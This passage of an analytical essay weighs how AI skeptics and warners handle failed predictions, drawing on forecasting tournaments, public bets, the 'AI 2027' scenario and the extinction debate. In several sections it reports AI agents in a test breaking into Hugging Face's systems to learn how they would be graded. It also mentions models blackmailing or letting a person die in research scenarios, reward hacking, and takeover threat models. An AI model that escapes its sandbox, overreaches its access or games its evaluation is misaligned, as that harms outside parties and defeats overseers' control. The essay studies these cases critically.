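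After the British election Stockwell pointed to visible harms other than changed results: voters who were unsure what was real, deepfake pornography of female politicians that might discourage women from standing, and abuse of a candidate whom people wrongly took for an AI invention. In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) he called such effects early signals of longer-term damage to democracy. His institute's May report had already included harassment and a degraded information space, along with the finding that AI had so far had little effect on results, so he was using criteria stated in advance rather than moving the goalposts. However, "degraded" has no threshold, and he offered no measurement from before the election to compare with.

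He also blamed exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions in which the rumor about the invented candidate could spread. He was acknowledging that warnings can do harm, so he was not trying very hard to protect the warning. In National Technology's *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*, he said people "should be reassured" by the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result, "but there can be no complacency". The caution against complacency would have been equally true after any election. The World Economic Forum's ranking is harder to judge, because calling something the most severe risk in the world doesn't tell us how to recognize a year in which it failed to materialize.

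### The charge that predictions of doom cannot be refuted

The most extreme warning, that advanced AI will kill everyone, is harder to check than warnings about elections, which recur. It concerns an event that can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the warning's best-known defenders have made it impossible to test. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and they write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

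Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods produce systems with preferences very different from human ones, whatever the developers intended. They argue that such a system, once powerful enough, would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own aims. Barnett and his coauthors agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a murderous superintelligence first, but they ask for a theory that also covers the weaker systems that already exist. Millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

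Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, since companies train it to seem friendly. Barnett and his coauthors reply that one could say the same about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The book's online appendix does offer specific evidence, citing six kinds of bad behavior by AI models. They include blackmail, choosing to let a person die in a scenario invented by researchers, and praising Hitler. Barnett and his coauthors say that all six are rare and recognizably human, so the theory that models imitate people fits them at least as well as the theory that models have alien drives.

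This last point is the most damaging, because it concerns whether the evidence can tell the two theories apart. It is consistent to discount friendly behavior and take blackmail seriously. If nearly every theory predicts friendly chatbots, their friendliness is weak evidence for any of them, while a rare event can be strong evidence. But blackmail supports the theory of alien drives only if it was less likely under the rival theory, and the human writing that the program learned from includes plenty of blackmailers. Barnett and his coauthors have a similar problem from the other side. If they count every bad act that a person might also commit as human, it is hard to think of one that would change their minds.

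They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of insisting, after each surprise, that their theories had always been compatible with it, which amounts to a charge of moving the goalposts. The essay quotes their book's explanation of why present systems are friendly, but nothing the two wrote before such systems existed, so a reader can't tell from the essay whether they changed their position.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter who signs as S.K. replies to the essay point by point. S.K. argues that AIs unaware that they could escape or take over the world might not try. On this view, the absence of plots among today's systems is what the theory predicts. That is a fair defense, but it means that the present good behavior of AI can't be used to test the theory, so another test is needed.

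When someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Yudkowsky had criticized the same insistence years before. Theory alone can justify a warning, as when an engineer condemns a bridge from the drawings. But other bridges have confirmed the engineer's equations, and Barnett and his coauthors say the theory behind the AI warnings lacks this kind of support.

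The deepest disagreement is over whether safety work on weak systems carries over to strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because the first system able to kill everyone has to be safe already, and methods that worked on harmless systems may fail on it. Barnett and his coauthors expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. In their view, people could observe and correct problems during that period, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

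Yudkowsky and Soares would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and everybody survived for a long time afterwards, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for their prediction. But they want to prevent this test. If governments took their advice and stopped, the prediction would remain exactly as credible as before, because there would be no comparison case to show whether stopping had saved anyone. The argument therefore has to be settled on predictions about the period before superintelligence. Those who expect training to fail should expect misbehavior to become more frequent and better concealed as systems improve, while those who trust gradual correction should expect it to become rarer. Researchers can test these predictions by counting cases of misbehavior, provided they agree beforehand on what counts as one.

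### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Hundreds of agents took part, apparently to find out how the test would grade them. OpenAI and Anthropic reported other incidents in which agents exceeded their limits.

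Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries.

Some people replied that the story was mainly publicity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that it was part of a messaging campaign that OpenAI began with GPT-2. He thinks the company calls its technology dangerous to convince investors and regulators that it is powerful. This is a somewhat plausible explanation for OpenAI's choice of words, such as "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art".

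That explanation of the incident fails because Hugging Face published its own account before it knew where the intrusion came from, so OpenAI could not have scripted that account. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the account already said an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack from end to end. Thickstun did not dispute the capability. He said that language models were getting quite good at finding security weaknesses and would continue to improve.

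Higgins (2026) offers a more substantial reply in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He says later reporting showed that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server, rather than "cheating" or "hacking". He blames the panic on journalists and other observers who accepted the industry's version.

The first half of this has good independent support from cybersecurity practitioners, who mostly agreed, and from the experts who told TechCrunch that the agents might have stayed inside the test environment if it had not had a flaw. But the flaw doesn't mean the agents were authorized to leave. Warnings about agents are always partly about what happens when a restriction fails. The reply would answer the warners if the people making it also predicted that such incidents will stop once companies take ordinary precautions,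 even as the agents become more capable.

Some people who stress OpenAI's mistakes are not risk skeptics. Nguyen and her coauthors say talk of "rogue" agents is wrong because it could help a company escape blame for its managers' decisions. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel made the same complaint to Straight Arrow in July. They want investigators to be harder on OpenAI, and their argument does not depend on the danger being small.

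Renato Marinho of the security firm Morphus Labs cautioned that the test measured the upper limit of technical capability in a scenario built to bring out this kind of behavior, according to Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit*. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards that its public products have. This is a sound reason not to infer that an ordinary customer's chatbot would do the same. But it is less reassuring than when such behavior stayed inside the laboratory, because this time it reached Hugging Face's real computers.

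The weakest reply is that the agents were only software doing what software does. Hindustan Times described the incident as an application that automated the discovery of weaknesses, "as it is supposed to". One can say this about any program after any accident, however severe.

Experts did not agree on how much had changed. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw an attempt to shift the blame, while cybersecurity experts saw an important change in the threats they face. By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were reporting that security practitioners generally did not consider the incidents a new milestone.

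### Who had said it would not happen?

No named risk skeptic is known to have moved the goalposts by saying before July 2026 that agents misbehave only in contrived tests and then explaining away the Hugging Face incident, though such a case may still turn up. Thickstun, Higgins and Marinho gave their opinions after the incident.

Some people still accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blog's author remembers when people dismissed worries about AI with phrases like "if you could magically get billions of dollars of compute". Companies then got the billions by ordinary means. The example illustrates the risk of dismissing a possibility as magical, but like most complaints about skeptics, it doesn't name any of them.

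Barnett and his coauthors come close to qualifying, since in November 2025 they called the bad behavior in Yudkowsky and Soares's list rare. But they did not say it never happens, and the same essay named reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by means its developers did not want, among the most plausible future risks. Agents that break rules to learn how a test will grade them fit that description fairly well, so the incident does not count against the essay. It also does little to refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who would have expected something like it too.

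In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), Gary Marcus, a capability skeptic who also worries about AI, endorsed a post by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must test them far more securely, but he objected to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. A reader can find that language absurd without disputing any of the facts about the incident.

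Kapoor and Narayanan's change of mind is the best documented among risk skeptics. In April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they described AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argued that keeping control would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Seventeen months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

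They made these admissions voluntarily. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they said that their claim about breakthroughs therefore still held. But they also conceded that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and called for urgent measures that include making companies liable for what their agents do. Whether such measures count as "drastic", the word on which the earlier essay's claim depended, is a matter of taste because the word has no clear boundary. They shifted their position in the direction the evidence supported, and said so.

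Their alternative is open to two objections. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough in it. If control fails, they can say that the investment was too small, unless they say beforehand how much is enough. Warners can similarly explain the absence of harm by saying that precautions worked. Both explanations need the same kind of evidence, such as fewer incidents at companies that adopted the recommended controls than at those that did not.

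Kapoor and Narayanan also count the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", which holds that dangerous behavior will become obvious while agents are still far from able to do serious harm. A first incident that came without warning and did enormous damage would refute it. They describe the agents of 2026 as "incompetent at hiding their traces", but the evidence includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would look the same if other agents had hidden their traces well. To check for this, they would need the same sort of search that a warner needs to establish a hidden harm, such as an independent audit of old test records that nobody had thought suspicious.

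## Forecasts and bets fixed in advance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, along with what they said when the predictions failed. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated how likely three outcomes were, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The three ratings had to add up to ten. Because Tetlock kept the ratings, no expert could claim afterwards to have expected something else.

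### Almost right, too early or unlucky

Experts who were wrong could still argue that the failure didn't count against their ideas. Tetlock described several of these defenses in his 2005 book. Some experts said they had been almost right. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point out that hard-liners attempted a coup in 1991 and might have succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, and that a country they had expected to break up might still do so. Still others blamed an outside shock, such as a market crash, that nobody could have foreseen.

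Tetlock suspected bias because experts used these defenses much more often after a failed forecast than after a successful one. If the coup nearly succeeded, the experts who had predicted the end of Communist rule were almost wrong, but people whose forecasts come true seldom mention how close they came to being wrong.

Tetlock called experts who explain most events by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". He found that hedgehogs used the defenses more often when their forecasts failed and changed their minds less. Thinking style predicted accuracy better than political opinions did. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarized the book, adds that the media prefer hedgehogs because they sound more decisive. If so, the best-known skeptics and warners in the AI debate are probably more inclined to make excuses than the experts who seldom appear in it.

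A written forecast makes each defense harder to use. If it includes a date, an event that hasn't happened by then counts as a miss, even if it may still happen later, and if it includes a threshold, so does a result that falls just short. Forecasters can also list in advance the shocks that would invalidate the test. People can still say they were right in spirit, but readers can check that claim against the written forecast that turned out to be false.

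### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, and Tetlock (2025) co-wrote the first peer-reviewed paper on it. The 169 participants were either experts on particular threats to humanity or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of them, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

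The superforecasters and the experts predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three written tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

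| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple choice in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise does not refute a forecast of 2.3 percent, because such events should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances raised all the scores, so it is fairer to count the four misses as one large mistake about the speed of AI.

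The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where optimism was a mistake. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but the pattern suggests that the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be hopeful about their own technology.

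Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. A skeptic or warner with a detailed theory of AI should therefore have to show that it predicts better than extending the current trend.

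One of the tournament's open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. With Bostrom as the judge, everyone will be able to agree on the answer without agreeing on a definition of AGI. But the answer will be about his opinion, so people who reject his definition will not have to change their minds.

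### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, with some exceptions. Two events happened earlier than he forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. One harm he expected, a rise in AI propaganda, did not happen.

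Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, so he is not an independent judge. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, has less reason to be generous. He doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he agrees that the 2021 scenario has "held up surprisingly well". Selection is still a problem, because many people have written about the future of AI and readers mostly remember the scenarios that came true. The tournament avoids this problem because the institute scored everyone who entered.

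The later scenario, "AI 2027", appeared in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming in 2027 and improve one another until they reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had both helped write the scenario, compared its first months with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that reality had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on things they could measure, and judged most of their other predictions to be on schedule.

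Their individual predictions varied in accuracy. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They had expected the company's value to reach $500 billion in June, but it did so in October.

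People who grade themselves can choose the most flattering method, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did not. Averaging their predictions one by one would have put the pace at 75 or 84 percent, depending on the kind of average. They preferred a lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, after a trial found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. One of them said on Second Thoughts that they still graded themselves against the original, higher estimate, which made their score worse.

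The organization METR measures how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Progress on this measure was 0.66 times as fast as the forecasters' published curve, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve from their model. Which curve to use is a harder choice because it depends on what is being judged. The published curve is fairer for judging what the forecasters told the public, since readers in 2025 saw that one, but the corrected curve is better for judging their theory. The forecasters reported both figures.

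They conclude that the scenario is late, which sounds like the timing defense that Tetlock described, but they also said how late. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The authors had doubts about the date before it began to slip, since Alexander's article introducing the scenario was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Still, anyone can postpone a prediction indefinitely, a year at a time. If the theory is sound, the expected date should get closer as time passes, but the authors report that their forecasts moved later during 2025.

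The grade may already be out of date. Williams cites a METR assessment, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025.

No one could expect a scenario this detailed to be correct throughout. If it contained only ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance of all ten coming true would be about 11 percent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful to think with. Critics who point to one wrong detail and admirers who point to one right one have therefore both shown very little.

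Some skeptics have also published their forecasts in advance. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) begins with its author imagining how he would gloat at Christmas 2027, then realizing that this wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. He predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully" improving itself. The deadline is clear, but "particularly" and "meaningfully" are vague, and people could already disagree about the first prediction after agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026.

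### Caplan's exams

Bets usually have stricter terms than scenarios, because each side knows the other will look for a loophole. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not master Caplan's exams within six years. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95 percent of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

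Under the terms, Caplan would give an AI his six most recent midterm exams by January 30, 2029, and grade them as he grades his students. If the AI got an A on at least five, Caplan would owe Barnett $500. If Barnett thought a grade was unfair, he could appeal to another economist. One reader objected at once, before any AI had passed, that exam results might have no bearing on whether AI could do a job.

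OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months later, and it scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. Caplan graded the exam himself, even though a high grade was against his interest. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, but friends assured him that it had no newer training data. He then tested it on an exam he had just written. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) quotes the biblical story of doubting Thomas, who believed only after touching the wounds, and reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class.

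Caplan had conceded the argument, but in March he expressly declined to concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That is consistent. Suppose that an AI gets an A on any one exam with probability p. Its chance of at least five A's in six exams is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

If p is 0.8, the AI's chance of winning the bet is about 66 percent, so a machine that usually gets A's could easily lose. If p is 0.9, its chance is about 89 percent and Caplan's is 11 percent, close to his own estimate. Barnett was equally careful. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure current AI was good enough to win.

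Barnett has also lost a bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. They record at the top of the offer that Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before most such predictions come due.

### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Alexander wrote that a slightly better language model would probably solve most such problems, and expected them to disappear within "a few months". A commenter named Vitor replied that truly solving them would be as hard as building full artificial intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, including one for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail.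 Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, a model given ten tries at each prompt produced at least one picture that was right in every detail for three of the five.

Three months later he declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected, and a company that employs people to evaluate AI output offered to judge. It credited him with one prompt out of five, and he withdrew the claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later scores.

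| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Outside evaluators |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Outside evaluators |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; the agreed judge confirmed that he had won |

The first two rows describe the same pictures. Alexander and the evaluators both applied the written terms but disagreed about whether a blob was a bell and whether a basketball was red or orange. In 2025 the agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, accepted a ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That was generous, but Alexander would still have had four correct prompts without that ruling.

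Alexander won the bet, but his informal forecast was wrong. The problem took two and a half to three years to solve, not a few months, and the deadline was late enough for him to win anyway. Vitor's forecast did worse, since GPT-4o could draw the pictures without being a full artificial intelligence. Vitor could reply that five prompts don't "truly" solve the problem, and Alexander gave some evidence for this by describing a more complicated picture of a fox that GPT-4o still got wrong. But Vitor had agreed to the five prompts, so a demand for harder ones would be a new test.

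Alexander headed the last part of his article with a mock obituary for his opponents' goalposts, and said Gary Marcus had declared in 2020 that making models larger had failed. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, someone who is apparently Marcus asked which of his claims was supposed to be wrong. He said his main claim, from 2022, was that more training data alone would not stop models from making things up and reasoning badly, and that this still seemed true. Another commenter replied with questions that Marcus had used to show GPT-2 was unreliable, which newer models answer perfectly. Alexander and Vitor could settle their dispute with a $100 payment, but Alexander and Marcus had no written terms, so they were again arguing about past statements.

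### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus did agree to written terms with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The most demanding are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

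They describe four of the tasks as normal for adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best people can do. Brundage therefore needs AI to succeed at least at two of the last four. One of those is translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. Even if AI does that and all six easier tasks, it must also succeed at the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. A reader commented that these three go beyond what he would expect of AGI, but Brundage accepted them, and both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

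Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. Brundage should therefore accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91 percent. In January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave him only a 17 percent chance and Marcus 83 percent. That forecast is too old to show who is ahead now. The deadline has not arrived, and the judges have not announced a ruling.

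If these are the ten requirements that Marcus later applied to GPT-6 Astra, he had published them twenty months before Astra appeared, which helps answer the accusation that he moved the goalposts. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably not count as a discovery under the bet's terms, because Alpöge also took part in the work.

Other disputes are likely, because the judges have "broad discretion" and must interpret words such as "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber". Marcus and Brundage have already clarified two tasks. After a mathematician raised concerns about the one on proofs, they limited it to proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. They both agreed to this change and made it openly before anyone had won, so neither was escaping a result.

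### The letter and the spirit

Even a bet with exact terms can fail to test what the two sides disagreed about. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not formally leave until January 31, 2020, so Caplan won by 30 days. Readers of his blog, Bet On It, still argue about whether he won on a technicality. One points out that the original disagreement was over whether the Union was about to collapse, which it was not, so if Caplan had lost, that would have been the technicality. A single country's departure was a poor proxy for a collapse.

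An undefined term can cause trouble in a bet. Freddie deBoer, a writer skeptical of AI, offered a wager that no "occupational category" in American statistics would lose half its jobs by February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling warned him that he could lose if some tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 for reasons unrelated to AI. When Caplan bet against Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI may transform the world economy, they tried to prevent the opposite problem. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promised to count "weird" production that official statistics might leave out, such as things that machines build for themselves in outer space.

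Forecasters can also misjudge their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in January. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and by summer she thought she had clearly been wrong. When she checked, the result was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Most people who misremember a prediction do so in their own favor, but with a written prediction they can correct mistakes in either direction.

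### Why good forecasts of ability leave the danger open

Overall, these results favor people who expected rapid progress over people who expected little. The superforecasters were too cautious about AI in 2022, and forecasters were later too cautious about the Riemann hypothesis. Caplan, Barnett and Besiroglu all admitted to having made the same mistake. The fastest forecasts, however, were often too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. But the same forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. This is why Williams calls the believers in imminent superintelligence "directionally" correct while still doubting their claims about speed and scale.

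Warners have also underestimated AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky volunteered on Econlib in 2017 that he had lost several thousand dollars betting against AlphaGo in its 2016 match with Lee Sedol.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction. There were only thirty-eight questions, spread over several subjects, so the comparison may have missed a weak link. But there is also no strong reason to expect one. Barnett and Besiroglu, for example, lost a bet about how soon AI would become powerful and changed their minds about its speed, but they did not conclude that it would kill everyone, and they later helped write the essay that calls predictions of doom unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo's forecasts of capability did well, but he expected more propaganda than appeared.

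Forecasts that give small probabilities are also hard to test. If a warner gives a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and a risk skeptic gives 0.1 percent, then the warner gives survival 90 percent and the skeptic gives it 99.9 percent. If people do survive, an observer who began by trusting the two equally should move only from 50 to about 53 percent (0.999 / 1.899) in favor of the skeptic. The gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad is much stronger evidence between the experts and the superforecasters, since by the same calculation it should move an observer from 50 to 79 percent in favor of the experts.

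Another problem with bets on extinction is that a warner who wins can't collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. One reader remarked that this was just a loan. The interest rate is about 5.5 percent a year above inflation over thirteen years, so someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could accept the same terms without expecting the world to end.

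## Where the two patterns match and where they differ

Few people in this dispute agreed beforehand on what would settle it, as Caplan and Yudkowsky did. Most had to explain an awkward outcome afterwards. The table compares ten such explanations, starting with doubts about AI's abilities, followed by warnings and then a risk skeptic's claim.

| Who | Claim | Awkward outcome | Reply | Independent evidence for the reply | Verdict |
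|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, chess | Digital computers can play chess only "to a small extent" | He lost to Mac Hack, and Deep Blue later beat the champion | He had described existing programs | His sentence was in the present tense, but his theory set a lasting limit | He set no standard to move; his theory failed |
| Hofstadter, chess | A program that can beat anyone will have general intelligence | Deep Blue had none | Chess does not require thought | Later programs played even better and gained no other abilities | Fair, though nobody can test for his new standard, a soul |
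| Unnamed skeptics, Turing test | Passing would show intelligence | GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games | The game tests how humanlike a machine seems | Interrogators mostly made small talk | Nobody has named a person who held both views |
| Chollet, ARC-AGI | Solving the puzzles would suggest human-like reasoning | o3 scored 87.5% | Models practice on similar puzzles | A tiny model trained only on ARC did well on version 1 and badly on version 2 | Fair; he named the weakness in 2019 |
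| De Toffoli and Duede, Riemann | People must be able to follow a proof | Software confirmed a proof that nobody fully understood | It is not yet a proof in the full sense | De Toffoli published a similar condition in 2021 | An old standard, but one for proofs, not for ability |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | People may misuse the model "at scale" | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | The staged release was a useful test case | OpenAI had called it an experiment in February | Fair; OpenAI released the model |
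| Stockwell, 2024 elections | Deepfakes threaten trust in elections | No evidence that they changed a result | The harm lies in confusion and harassment | His institute had named such harms in May, but gave no earlier measurement | Fair, but too vague to refute |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, "AI 2027" | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace | It will come later, by a stated amount | Test scores and revenue that others can check | Fair, unless the date keeps slipping |
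| Yudkowsky and Soares, extinction | A superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone | Present systems mostly behave well | Weak systems reveal little about strong ones | Rare misbehavior, which a rival theory explains equally well | Unsettled without predictions about the years before |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, control | People can keep control without drastic measures | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Known precautions would have stopped them | The test environment had a flaw | Fair, with admitted mistakes; they don't define "enough" investment |

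The most common fault in the last column is vague wording. Nobody knows how to recognize a soul, a degraded information space or enough investment in control, so people who use these terms are hard to prove wrong.

### What the replies have in common

In the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander criticized each other's forecasts in similar ways. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander wrote that Pinker had doubted at each stage since GPT-2 that AI would become more intelligent, and that each time it did. In 2023, for example, Pinker had noted that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out that Alexander and his co-authors on "AI 2027" had called 2027 the single most likely year, and that 2027 was six weeks away.

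Pinker's point is weaker than it sounds, because in the scenario he quotes, superintelligence arrives in 2027 but AI doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will count against the scenario's timetable but not yet against its prediction that AI kills everyone. Alexander's charge is stronger because the newer models already exist, though a model can improve without improving "exponentially", the word Pinker used in 2023.

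A skeptic can say after any success that the hard part is still ahead, and a warner can say after any year without the predicted harm that the warning worked or that the danger is still to come. Either may be right, as were the people who said in 1997 that language would be much harder for computers than chess. But someone who would give the same reply after every outcome isn't using outcomes as evidence, so other people can't learn anything about AI from that person's confidence.

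Other people can also change someone's claim when they repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his sentence and then restates it as a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same deadline. But Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036. If he says in 2031 that his forecast has five years left, readers who remember only the newspaper's version will think he has moved the goalposts.

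### Repeating a test and repeating history

Anyone who doubts that a machine did something can usually check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes testing the Riemann proof on his university's computers the day after the announcement. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the work.

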